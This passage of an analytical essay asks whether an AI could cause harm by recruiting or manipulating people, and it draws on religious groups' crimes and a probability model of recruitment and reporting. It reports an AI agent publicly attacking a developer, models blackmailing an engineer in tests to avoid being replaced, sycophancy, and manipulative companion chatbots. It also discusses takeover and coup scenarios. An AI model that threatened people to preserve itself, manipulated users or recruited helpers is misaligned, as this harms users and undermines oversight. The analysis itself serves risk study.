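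It is less certain that the agent came up with the idea of attacking Shambaugh. Willison thinks an agent could have done this by itself, but notes that a person could just as easily have told it to. Shambaugh later found that the agent had published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. No one person could have kept that up by hand, so software was doing the work, but this doesn't show who chose the target.

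The agent's operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In messages that the AI Incident Database (2026) reprints with Shambaugh's commentary, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. He usually answered the agent's reports with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The file describing the agent's personality included an instruction not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while posing as an AI.

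These odds seem reasonable, though they rest partly on statements from someone nobody can identify. The operator's conduct looks bad on any of the three accounts. By his own account, he let an agent speak publicly, told it not to consult him, and left it running for six days after the attack.

### Blackmail in an invented company

The pressure on Shambaugh was public, but a threat can also be private. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4 would make a private threat. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement would have similar values, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*.

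The scenario left the model only two real options: accept replacement or attempt blackmail (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic reported that the model generally preferred ethical ways to preserve itself when it had any. A month later, the company published results for other developers' models. Fortune (2025) gives the blackmail rates as 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

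Critics think such numbers reflect the story more than the models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this research with attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers assumed they would recognise language when they saw it. It objects that many studies place a model in an elaborate fiction that seems designed to draw out unethical behaviour, then report that behaviour as evidence of scheming. Anthropic itself called a harsher scenario, in which models could let an executive die, "extremely contrived".

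*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* replies that it is useful to know which situations lead a model to misbehave, even if they are artificial. Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The experiments show that models from several companies can make threats without being asked to, but they can't show how often a model would do so at work, where it would rarely find an employee's secret and a notice of its own replacement in the same inbox.

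Part of the criticism of the blackmail scenario doesn't apply to AISI's incident. AISI's agents were dealing with real people, and nobody had written a story in which deception was the solution. But the faulty instructions in some runs implied that honest methods would fail, which is close to what critics disliked about that scenario.

The blackmail experiments have a larger gap as evidence that an AI can act through people. The engineer did not exist, so nobody had to decide whether to give in. The 96% rate is how often the model produced a threat, which is only the first step from output to harm.

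The demand was also modest, because the engineer only had to do nothing and leave the model running. Forcing him to build or carry something would take many separate acts, and he could do each one badly on purpose. He would also know that the AI was acting against him, unlike someone it had persuaded or deceived.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said it felt like losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. The strength of the reaction surprised researchers at OpenAI, according to the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*.

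Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found that some users had built their work around GPT-4o, while others had become attached to it as a companion. Losing the choice of model seems to have turned their private complaints into a campaign. So not everyone who wanted GPT-4o back was loyal to it, since some may only have wanted to keep a familiar tool for their work.

OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Despite petitions and angry posts, the company went ahead this time.

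These users did nothing wrong by complaining, signing petitions and threatening to cancel their subscriptions. Their protest in 2025 kept a model in service for about six months after its developer had tried to retire it, even though the model had not asked them to do anything. Such supporters would have been useful to an AI that wanted to stay in operation. The model's second withdrawal suggests that a company can ignore them when there are few of them.

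The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* notes that GPT-4o was merely flattering people, and asks readers to imagine what a clever AI could do if it were actually trying to gather supporters. The question is fair, but trying harder might not win proportionately more loyalty. People often become suspicious when they notice that someone wants something from them, and GPT-4o may have appealed to users partly because it seemed to want nothing.

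### Seeking loyalty and receiving it

An AI seeks loyalty if it chooses what to say based on how much it will increase the user's attachment. Users may feel just as devoted to an AI that doesn't do this, so the strength of their devotion is no evidence of whether the AI is seeking it.

Training explains GPT-4o's flattery more simply than the idea that the model was seeking supporters. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively agreeable, and said it had given too much weight in training to users' immediate reactions, such as a thumbs-up. People tend to approve of answers that praise them, so training on approval produces praise, and users can become attached to the model as a side effect.

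Developers can tell whether a chatbot seeks a user's approval or his attachment only when pleasing him and keeping him call for different answers. For example, a lonely man might tell his chatbot that he is excited about joining a choir, which will take up the evenings he usually spends talking to it. A system that seeks approval will encourage him, while one that seeks attachment will look for reasons he shouldn't join. Developers can test for manipulation this way, but one conversation proves little, because there can also be honest reasons to warn someone about a choir.

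Emotional pressure on users may also serve the company's aims. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the reply used emotional pressure, such as guilt, to keep the user talking. A firm that earns money from the time people spend in its app has an obvious reason to want this, or at least to avoid looking too hard for it. By the distinctions used so far, this is a company using AI output for its own ends, but it could still leave some users willing to do a favour for a chatbot.

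Some chatbot personas seem to ask for help. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong. She collected public posts by users who believed their chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had awakened as a being with its own name and mission. Many published their chatbot's manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. Some also shared texts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

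Judging only by what the users did, an AI recruited people to spread it. But a chain letter also gets people to copy it, though it has no intentions. If thousands of personas produce different texts, the ones that include a request to pass them on will become the most common, whether or not any model was aiming at that.

Lopez's evidence consists of posts she found, so we can't tell from it how common such users are. It also leaves out anyone who followed a persona's wishes in private. The users she found mostly wrote and posted things for their personas, and none of that work comes close to a physical attack.

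### When a chatbot approves of violence

Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle after his Replika companion approved of his plan to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with the companion in the preceding weeks. In October 2023, he received a nine-year sentence, beginning in a secure hospital.

He wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919, and had applied for military and police posts earlier in 2021 to get close to the royal family. The chatbot therefore did not recruit him, though it may have made him feel less alone with his plan. Because of his illness, the case is weak evidence of how a healthy user would respond to the same messages.

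Chail hurt nobody, but a later case in Connecticut involves two deaths. In December 2025 the estate of an 83-year-old woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and then himself. This is an allegation, and the delusions may have led to the same deaths without a chatbot. If it is true, ChatGPT caused lethal human-mediated harm without having any goal that the woman's death would serve.

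Neither man was carrying out an AI's plan. These cases support only the narrower conclusion that a chatbot's habit of agreeing can be dangerous when the user already intends violence or has lost touch with reality. An AI with its own plan would also need to direct people, which is difficult when they are in such a state. A chatbot could encourage Chail, for example, but it would have had little chance of getting him to carry out a complex project such as building a factory.

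### People who want AI to take over

Some people, including a few who are prominent in the field, think AI should eventually succeed humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued in talks since 2023 that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Google co-founder Larry Page defending digital life as a desirable next step in evolution and accusing Elon Musk of prejudice in favour of his own species.

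People who argue that machines should succeed humanity usually say that humanity is valuable for its intelligence and its capacity to understand and create. Machines may come to have more of these qualities than people do, they say, and parents don't normally resent children who surpass them. But parents also don't expect their children to replace them by force, and people alive now have a claim to go on living whatever comes after them. Nobody knows whether such machines would experience anything. If they wouldn't, succession would leave a universe full of intelligent activity with nobody to enjoy it. Even if succession is inevitable, that isn't a reason to welcome it, any more than death's inevitability is a reason to welcome death.

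Someone who believes that AI should take over has a motive for helping it that does not depend on pay, orders or friendship. An AI would only need to persuade this person that the time had come to act. But approving of an outcome is very different from committing a crime to bring it about. Sutton's claim is about the long-term future, and he has made it openly. Most people with radical opinions about the future never hurt anyone, although a few organisations have killed for theirs.

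### Has any employee acted for an AI?

There is no publicly known case of an employee, or of someone who believes that AI should succeed humanity, sabotaging a company or injuring someone because an AI persuaded, threatened or charmed them. This is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it may seem, because companies rarely publicise betrayals by their own staff and a careful helper would try to leave no trace.

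In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He said that LaMDA asked for a lawyer and that he invited one to his house to talk to it. He also took complaints about Google to Congress and published his conversations with LaMDA. Google suspended him, then dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. He disputed the company's view and thought he was doing his duty to a person.

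Lemoine broke his employer's rules partly at the request of a chatbot much weaker than those of 2026, so a model doesn't need to be exceptionally persuasive to win over an employee. LaMDA produced text that a sympathetic listener took as a plea, but there is no good evidence that it was seeking an ally. Lemoine harmed nobody, and he acted openly because he expected others to agree with him once they had read the conversations. His openness allowed Google to respond within days. An employee who expected colleagues to object would have had more reason to keep quiet, but would then have had to act without their help, which is harder.

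## Organisations that caused harm out of ideological conviction

Blake Lemoine acted alone, so he could do little more than argue for what he believed about LaMDA. People who share a conviction can divide up work, pool their money and stop one another from leaving. Three religious movements used these advantages to commit serious crimes: Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh in Oregon, and the Guardian's Office of the Church of Scientology. Their leaders stayed away from the scene while other people carried out the crimes, and an AI without a body would also need people to act for it.

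### Aum Shinrikyo

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 and later took the name Shoko Asahara. His group, Aum Shinrikyo, had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Much of what outsiders know about its leadership comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues. They interviewed five named former members, three of them on death row. These men were recalling events from 15 or 20 years earlier and had reasons to say they had only followed orders, though the researchers found they often accepted blame.

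The most committed members became monks and nuns, gave Aum everything they owned and broke off contact with their families. Several were scientists. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Seiichi Endo was a graduate student working on viruses, Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor. They joined for yoga or to make sense of strange experiences, such as Tsuchiya's feeling that he had left his body, before anyone had asked them to build weapons.

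Aum's first known crime was covering up a death. In September 1988, a follower drowned during religious training while the group was applying for legal status as a religious corporation. Asahara told his senior followers that publicity would slow the group's growth, and asked for their opinions. Nobody disagreed, and they burned the body. When a friend of the dead man who knew what had happened decided to leave the group early in 1989, Asahara sent five followers to kill him.

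One of the five, Toshihiro Ouchi, later told a court that Asahara always used several people for a crime. They could watch one another, and each assumed that somebody else would speak up if the act was wrong. Asahara gave the killers a religious justification only about two months after the killing, when he preached that an enlightened person may kill someone who is storing up bad karma, to save the victim from hell.

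Tokyo's government at first refused Aum's application because parents had complained that the group was taking their children. Members harassed officials and threatened to sue the governor, and in August 1989 the government gave in and approved the application. Approval gave Aum tax advantages and some protection from state interference. In November, six followers killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Nakagawa, one of the six, had become a monk only that August.

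The killings left Nakagawa nervous and depressed. On Asahara's orders, followers shut him for a month in a cell barely large enough to lie down in, where a video of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that this strengthened his trust in Asahara. When they asked whether he had regretted any of the later violence, he said that unfortunately he had not.

Asahara also tried to gain power legally. Aum put up 25 candidates, including Asahara, in the parliamentary election of February 1990. He won 1,783 votes out of about 500,000, and the campaign cost roughly $7 million. Many of the monks and nuns who campaigned left Aum after experiencing ordinary life. Asahara decided that the public was not worth saving and ordered Aum to develop biological weapons.

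These weapons failed. In 1990 followers sprayed a liquid from trucks near targets that included the parliament and an airport, but nobody fell ill or noticed. Further attempts in 1993 also failed. Danzig and colleagues blame this partly on how Aum worked. Endo kept control of the programme because of his religious standing and his success at raising money, although he specialised in viruses and the programme used bacteria. Tsuchiya, the more skilled scientist, had a low rank and little say. Fear of discovery kept the leaders from consulting outsiders. When an attack failed, Endo blamed the equipment, while others blamed the material he had produced.

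Some of Asahara's other projects were fantasies. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that members bought land in Australia to look for uranium and searched Nikola Tesla's papers for ideas about a machine that could cause earthquakes.

The chemical programme got further. About 100 followers helped to build and run a factory for sarin, a nerve agent. Asahara demanded two tonnes a day, and the builders rushed. After leaks and a serious accident, the factory never reached production. But the group had made smaller amounts in its laboratories. In June 1994 followers released some in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges who were about to rule on a case involving Aum. Eight people died. The police focused their investigation on a local man who was himself a victim.

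About a dozen people in Aum's inner circle carried out the attacks, according to Bleek. Other followers helped, often without knowing it, for instance by working in the factories. Danzig and colleagues found that members outside the leadership generally expected enemies to attack the group and thought they were preparing to defend it.

Aum's lawful operations supplied nearly everything the attackers used. Aum ran shops, restaurants and a hospital, and bought land through a front company. In 1996 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld an order dissolving the religious corporation, finding that Asahara and his senior followers had used its believers, premises and money to make sarin. Aum also sought supplies abroad. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reported that some American companies grew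 suspicious of Aum's orders and some sales fell through, while other companies didn't ask the right questions or didn't care. No American agency had thought the group dangerous.

In November 1994 the police found chemical traces of sarin production in soil outside the factory. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police needed evidence of another crime. When the press reported the traces on 1 January 1995, Aum's leaders had their stocks destroyed and put a statue of the Buddha at the factory entrance. The police then used a fingerprint to link a member to a kidnapping, and planned a search for 22 March. Aum learned of the plan and attacked first. On 20 March five followers, each with a driver, released hastily made sarin on Tokyo subway trains that ran close to police headquarters.

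The attack killed 13 people. The official count of injured passed 6,000, but it includes almost everyone who sought compensation, and probably only several hundred people suffered serious physical injuries. Danzig and colleagues think the attack would have killed more people if Aum had not destroyed its better stocks in January. Fear of the police had held the group back for years, but it also led the group to attack in the end. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

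### The Rajneesh commune

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a ranch in Wasco County, Oregon. They built a town there for several thousand people, incorporated it as the city of Rajneeshpuram and gave it a police force. Many neighbours objected, and the commune fought with the county over permission to build. Two of the three seats on the county's governing body were up for election in November 1984.

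Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, ran the commune from day to day. As part of a plan she and her circle made to win the election, the commune brought in more than 2,000 homeless people from American cities, who could register to vote, and a small group looked for ways to make other residents too ill to vote. When county officials visited in August, followers gave two of them contaminated water, and both fell ill. In September, followers contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, the largest town in the county, as a trial for election day.

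*A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars* (Török, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997) reports 751 cases of salmonella poisoning, most of them linked to ten restaurants. At least 45 people went to hospital, but nobody died.

The plan still failed. State officials insisted on checking the new voters one by one, the commune gave up on the election, and its followers did not repeat the poisonings in November.

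It is unclear how much of the plan was Rajneesh's. He had stopped speaking in public in 1981 and began again only at the end of October 1984, after the poisonings. In the meantime Sheela saw him privately and told everyone else what he wanted. The journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad report in *Germs* (2001) that when followers hesitated, she played them a tape of Rajneesh. It was hard to make out, but in it he said that if things had to be done to preserve his vision, they should do them. She told them this included killing. The story comes from the commune's mayor, who testified for the prosecution and had his own reasons to blame her. Investigators never proved that Rajneesh had ordered the poisonings.

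W. Seth Carus, who studies the criminal use of disease, estimates in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2001) that about a dozen people took part in the plots. At most four worked in the laboratory, and some of them may not have known what their work was for.

The laboratory belonged to the Rajneesh Medical Corporation, which ran the commune's clinic. It had a state licence, so suppliers had no reason to find its orders strange. Ma Anand Puja, the nurse in charge, belonged to Sheela's circle. Most residents knew nothing they could report. Those who did know depended on the commune for their homes, their friends and their access to Rajneesh. Sheela's people were also secretly recording telephone calls and conversations in rooms across the town.

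Outsiders also missed the crime at first. Health officials considered deliberate contamination but thought it unlikely, and an early report attributed the outbreak to poor hygiene among restaurant staff. That explanation never fitted well, because the affected restaurants had no supplier, water source or food in common, according to the Outbreak Database's *1984 Outbreak of Salmonella Typhimurium Infections*. A local congressman accused the commune in February 1985, with little effect.

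A quarrel among the group's leaders ended it. Sheela left for Europe in September 1985, and Rajneesh told the press that she had poisoned people. The police searched the commune in early October and found the outbreak strain in the clinic's laboratory. Sheela and Puja pleaded guilty and served a little over two years in prison. Rajneesh left the United States after a plea bargain over immigration offences.

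### The Guardian's Office

L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, set up the Guardian's Office in March 1966 to protect his church from its opponents. *The Guardian Unguarded*, a chapter of Jon Atack's history of the movement, opens with a line Hubbard wrote in 1965: "There is no more ethical group on this planet than ourselves."

In 1973 Hubbard wrote the Snow White Program. Its stated aim was to find false reports about Scientology in government files and get them removed by legal means. His subordinates expanded it to include crimes. In October 1974 Jane Kember, who ran the Guardian's Office from England, issued Guardian Order 1361, instructing staff to infiltrate the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. Whether Hubbard knew about the crimes remains in dispute.

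Michael Meisner, an official of the Guardian's Office in Washington, managed the work. On 1 November 1974 his colleagues bugged a conference room at the IRS. Gerald Wolfe got a job there as a typist, and Sharon Thomas became a secretary at the Department of Justice. Over the next year and a half, they and Meisner copied or stole thousands of pages. The office gave awards to staff who worked on the operation, according to the *Stipulation of Evidence*, an account of the facts that the defendants accepted in 1979.

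The office put its reports in writing. In October 1975, for example, Meisner wrote a memorandum about a stolen transcript in which a California official had questioned a former Scientologist. Cindy Raymond, a colleague in the American headquarters, sent the memorandum to England through a chain of other officials, with a separate copy for Hubbard's wife, Mary Sue, who supervised the whole office. The routing involved nine people, including Meisner and Raymond.

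A grand jury later indicted eleven people. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States v. Hubbard*, noted that seven of the nine defendants then before it had held official posts in the Guardian's Office. The other two were Wolfe and Thomas. It is uncertain how many more people knew, but ordinary Scientologists taking courses had no reason to see the memoranda.

The church supplied staff, offices, lawyers and a courier system. The government unknowingly supplied passes and the use of office photocopiers, because Wolfe and Thomas held real government jobs.

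Nobody was injured in the burglaries, so Snow White is weaker evidence about physical harm than the other two cases. But the same office also planned to have a journalist, Paulette Cooper, put in prison or a mental hospital. Its staff justified these actions as self-defence. A senior official quoted in Atack's chapter said the church needed a militant organisation to shield it so that everyone else could work in peace. The IRS really was challenging the church's tax exemption, which must have made the threat easier to believe.

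In 1976 a night librarian at the federal courthouse in Washington became suspicious of Meisner and Wolfe and reported them, which stopped the thefts. The FBI arrested Wolfe, and the Guardian's Office hid Meisner. His superiors removed him from his post, told him to cut his visible ties to the office and moved him into a motel. As he grew restless, they put him under guard. He escaped and went to the FBI in June 1977.

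On 8 July agents searched three church premises at the same time and took away tens of thousands of documents, according to *United States v. Hubbard* (1979). Routing slips and initials had helped the office run smoothly, and prosecutors used them to show who had known. In *United States of America v. Henning Heldt and Duke Snider* (1981), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of all nine defendants. Mary Sue Hubbard received a five-year sentence and served about a year. Prosecutors named her husband as a co-conspirator but never charged him.

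### A dozen people and a large organisation

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Rajneesh commune | Guardian's Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| People known to have taken part | about a dozen attackers | about a dozen plotters | eleven people indicted |
| First known killing, poisoning or bugging | February 1989 | August 1984 | November 1974 |
| Police search that broke the group | March 1995 | October 1985 | July 1977 |
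| Time between the two | 6 years | 13 months | 2 years 8 months |

The participant counts measure different things, and all of them are minimums. Still, each group needed very few people who understood the crime, because a much larger organisation provided money, premises and a respectable name. Many of its members helped unwittingly, and they were far more useful than the taskers on a hiring site because they worked full time, stayed for years and trusted whoever gave them instructions.

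These cases also weaken the common objection that sane, educated people would refuse to do anything terrible for an AI. A nurse helped to poison a town, and Aum's killers included a doctor and an engineer. According to Danzig and colleagues, Aum had not sought out violent recruits.

Members of these organisations also acted for status and reward. Some of the Aum members who planned the murder of Sakamoto seem to have been eager because it would raise their standing, and the Guardian's Office rewarded its burglars. The engineers at Topf and Sons similarly wanted commissions and recognition. Conviction seems to have mattered most at the beginning, when it led people to let the organisation decide for them and to give it their savings. Later, guilt helped to keep them in. Bleek thinks that Aum's early crimes made the later ones easier to commit and made it hard to leave, since anyone who left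 was already a criminal.

None of the three leaders carried out the acts himself. Asahara gave orders in person, Rajneesh had a secretary who reported his wishes, and Hubbard wrote a programme that other people turned into instructions. Only Asahara, the most directly involved, went to prison for the crimes his group is remembered for.

### If the leader were an AI

Hubbard's case comes closest to an AI acting through people, because he may have contributed only text. A present-day language model could write a document like the Snow White Program in a minute, but Hubbard's staff would have ignored the same document from an unknown author. He had spent more than twenty years building a movement whose staff treated his writings as binding, and had married one of the people who enforced them.

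An AI would also need people like Sheela and Kember, who could call a meeting, notice who looked doubtful and follow up the next day. Such deputies have aims of their own. Someone like Sheela, running a group devoted to an AI, could ask the model the same question until it gave an answer she liked, then read that answer to anyone who hesitated. The group would be serving her aims, and the AI might have none. But a chatbot's followers could check her claims in a way that Rajneesh's followers could not, since they were unable to ask him whether the tape meant what Sheela said it did. Each follower could ask their own copy of the chatbot, and some would probably get a different answer.

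Much of the leaders' power came from members living together. During the month Nakagawa spent in the cell, a recorded voice calmed him. An AI could have done better, since it could have answered him, but somebody still had to lock the door, bring the food and keep the video running. Aum's monks and nuns also lived among people who all believed the same things, and when the election campaign took some of them out into ordinary streets, many never came back. Most people who feel attached to a chatbot today still have neighbours and colleagues who talk to them about other things.

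A person can become deeply committed in under two years. Nakagawa joined Aum in February 1988 and helped to kill a family 21 months later. For most of that time he was not living as a monk. This is still far longer than the 14-minute conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, whose effects had largely faded within months.

An AI would have an advantage over any human leader because it would have time for every follower. By 1988 Asahara had too many new followers to initiate each one himself, so Aum sold substitutes, including cups of his bathwater. An AI could talk to 10,000 followers every evening and remember what each one feared. Nobody has tested whether this would produce the kind of loyalty that Asahara got from the few people he knew well. Followers might also become attached to the AI but take little interest in one another, and so fail to form an organisation.

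### The groups that harmed nobody

 

These three groups are famous because they committed crimes, so they can show that devotion sometimes leads to serious harm, but not how often. Suppose 1,000 groups have a revered leader, a remote compound and followers who have given up everything, and three of them turn to serious crime. Anyone who studies only those three will find a revered leader and a compound every time, even though the other 997 have the same features and commit no serious crime. These numbers are invented because nobody has a full list of such groups.

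Before founding Aum, Asahara belonged to a Buddhist movement called Agonshu. Like Aum, Agonshu urged its members to devote themselves to the group and cut off contact with their families, according to Danzig and colleagues, but it did not make nerve gas. Even within Aum, thousands of people believed what Asahara taught and attacked nobody.

After the subway attack, several senior American politicians and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). They made the same mistake of generalising from an extremely unusual group.

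Even a low rate of violence can produce many violent groups if the total number of groups is very large. If a popular AI model attracted 100,000 small groups of admirers, and three in 1,000 became violent as Aum did, there would be 300 violent groups. The actual rate would surely be much lower, because few of these groups would have compounds, money or a shared daily life. But no one has measured it, and it can't be estimated from the three cases.

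### What a capable adviser would change

Although Aum had millions of dollars, trained scientists and years of little police interference, it fell far short of the catastrophe that Asahara wanted. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes this to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. A capable AI adviser might have removed some of these obstacles. The murderous aim would still have been Asahara's, so Aum's case is mainly relevant to what AI might enable people to do.

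The conflict between secrecy and expertise is probably the obstacle that an AI adviser could reduce most. Aum kept its weapons work among a few trusted followers, which protected the secret but left people doing jobs they had no training for. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same choice. A group that could consult an AI would not have to recruit a specialist who might be horrified and go to the police. However, the AI might refuse to help, and the company that developed it might notice the questions and discover the group's secret.

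An AI adviser might also have given an honest second opinion. Endo's standing protected his programme from criticism, and nobody could say whether the equipment or the product was at fault. An AI would have had no rank to lose by criticising the programme. But chatbots have often told users what they wanted to hear, as GPT-4o did, and such a chatbot might also have endorsed bad ideas like the earthquake machine.

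Asahara would not have listened to better advice. Bleek reports that after the biological attacks failed, Asahara concluded that American warnings about such weapons must be a trick to make groups like his waste their time. A leader who reasons like this can ignore an AI's advice as easily as a chemist's. An AI would remove this obstacle only if it were in charge and pursued its aim more steadily than Asahara did. The agents that have run real shops so far, such as Claudius and Luna, have not pursued their aims steadily.

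Practical skill is harder to pass on. Danzig and colleagues distinguish between what people can learn from books and what they can learn only by doing the work, and they think a lack of hands-on experience held back Aum's biologists in particular. Aum's members also had repeated accidents. An AI can explain a procedure and look at photographs of the result, which might shorten the learning, but it can't give a follower steady hands or the ability to notice when something smells wrong.

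An adviser could do even less about what other people notice or reveal. Aum's neighbours complained about the stench from its buildings, some suppliers became suspicious, a senior member ran off with $1.5 million and then asked Asahara for money to keep quiet, and the police slowly gathered evidence. Each new participant is another person who might talk. An AI could warn a leader about these dangers, but the warning would not stop neighbours from smelling the gas.

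Researchers disagree about how reassuring Aum's failures are. Bleek concludes that biological attacks are harder than public discussion often suggests, but adds that a failed attack may be a sign of a later one that succeeds. Danzig and colleagues give more weight to Aum's persistence. The group abandoned its weapons programmes several times, returned to them each time with changes, and eventually killed people. The evidence favours Danzig and colleagues on this point, because a group that survives its failures can learn from them. Aum survived for six years mainly because the police did not follow up on what they had found.

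## When people refuse, report or fail

An AI that needs people to act for it can't hide from all of them, just as a human group can't. Anyone it approaches may refuse, go to the police or botch the job. This is the main reason to expect that the harm an AI causes through people will stay small, and the same reasoning has long applied to governments. However, Aum Shinrikyo's crimes went on for six years even though parents, neighbours and suppliers kept noticing things that troubled them.

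### Rulers and their subordinates

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how AI might help a small group seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. They say people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history.

One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973. President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals didn't save the prosecutor's job, but they were public, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, whose work helped end his presidency the following year. If both men had quietly made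 excuses instead, they would only have delayed the dismissal by an evening.

The possibility of refusal is a weaker check than it sounds, because a ruler needs help from some people and only inaction from the rest. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces did not intervene.

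The check also weakens as machines replace staff. An army of robots that obeyed one person would contain nobody who could refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mainly about human leaders who use such machines, but their reasoning also applies to an AI with a harmful aim of its own. They say the danger depends on AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and their full-automation scenarios also need robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. The robots of 2026 are nowhere near able to do this, so anyone who wants large-scale physical work done still has to ask people to do it.

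### Ten places to fill

Suppose an AI must recruit ten people for a harmful plan, and everyone it asks understands the purpose. Each person accepts with probability *a*, reports the request with probability *s*, or otherwise declines and tells no one. A report ends the plan. If someone declines without reporting, the AI asks another person.

Silent refusals affect only how many people the AI has to ask, so we can leave them out of the calculation. Of the people who either accept (*a*) or report (*s*), a share *a*/(*a* + *s*) accept. The chance of filling *n* places before anybody reports is therefore (*a*/(*a* + *s*))ⁿ.

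The table uses invented numbers, with 30% of people accepting.

| Places to fill | Chance of success if 5% report | Chance of success if 1% report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 94% |
| 10 | 21% | 72% |
| 30 | 1% | 37% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 4% |

If people were ten times less willing to help, but also ten times less likely to report, every figure in the table would stay the same. The AI would have to ask about 333 people instead of 33 to fill ten places, which would take longer, but the ratio of acceptances to reports would be the same. It is therefore only mildly comforting that most people would never help an AI to do harm, because whether they report the request after refusing matters more.

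The table also shows why the number of helpers is so important. At these rates, a superintelligence that needs only two assistants, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, runs little risk of being reported. Karnofsky's scenario involves far more human allies, and at least one of them would almost certainly report it.

Nobody has measured *a* and *s* for requests from an AI, but *To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) came close to measuring them for requests from a person. An experimenter asked 149 students to write an enthusiastic statement persuading fellow students to join a distressing study of sensory deprivation, without mentioning its bad effects. 114 complied, 21 refused and 14 reported him to an ethics committee. At that ratio, about eight acceptances to each report, an AI would have a 31% chance of filling ten places before anyone reported it.

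The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Nearly two-thirds said they would report the experimenter, and fewer than 4% thought they would write the statement. The experiment suggests that we shouldn't estimate *s* by asking people what they would do. It is a poor guide to violent crime, though, where far fewer people would agree and more of the others would presumably call the police.

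### When nobody speaks up

The formula counts only people who understand what they are joining. Unwitting couriers have nothing to report, so the formula overstates the risk to an AI that uses them. But it also leaves out people who are never approached, such as the librarian who reported the Guardian's Office burglars and whoever publicly challenged the malicious code after the maintainer in AISI's incident refused it.

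The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues who share a belief tend to stay silent together. Suppose that half of all groups consist of believers who never report, and that people in the other half report 10% of the time. The average reporting rate is still 5%, but the AI fills ten places in 53% of cases instead of 21%, because it always succeeds with the believers and succeeds about 6% of the time with the others. An AI that could identify the groups of believers would succeed even more often.

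People with different beliefs can all stay silent if each thinks resistance is hopeless. Forethought observes that coups often succeed because they appear certain to. In one of its invented scenarios, most officers in an army consult the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An officer who would have resisted if he expected others to join him might instead stay in barracks.

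An AI could also contact many people at the same time. If it wrote to 1,000 people at the rates in the table's first column of results, about 300 would accept, far more than it needed, and 50 would report it. A plan that takes an hour might still succeed, but one that takes a year almost certainly would not, because 50 complaints about similar messages are easy to connect, and the company running the AI could search its records for the other messages. Approaching people one at a time is slower but exposes much less.

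### Reports that nobody acts on

A report that everyone ignores has the same effect as a silent refusal. If the authorities follow up only one report in five, a 5% reporting rate protects people no better than a 1% rate would if every report were followed up. The AI's chance of filling ten places then rises from 21% to 72%.

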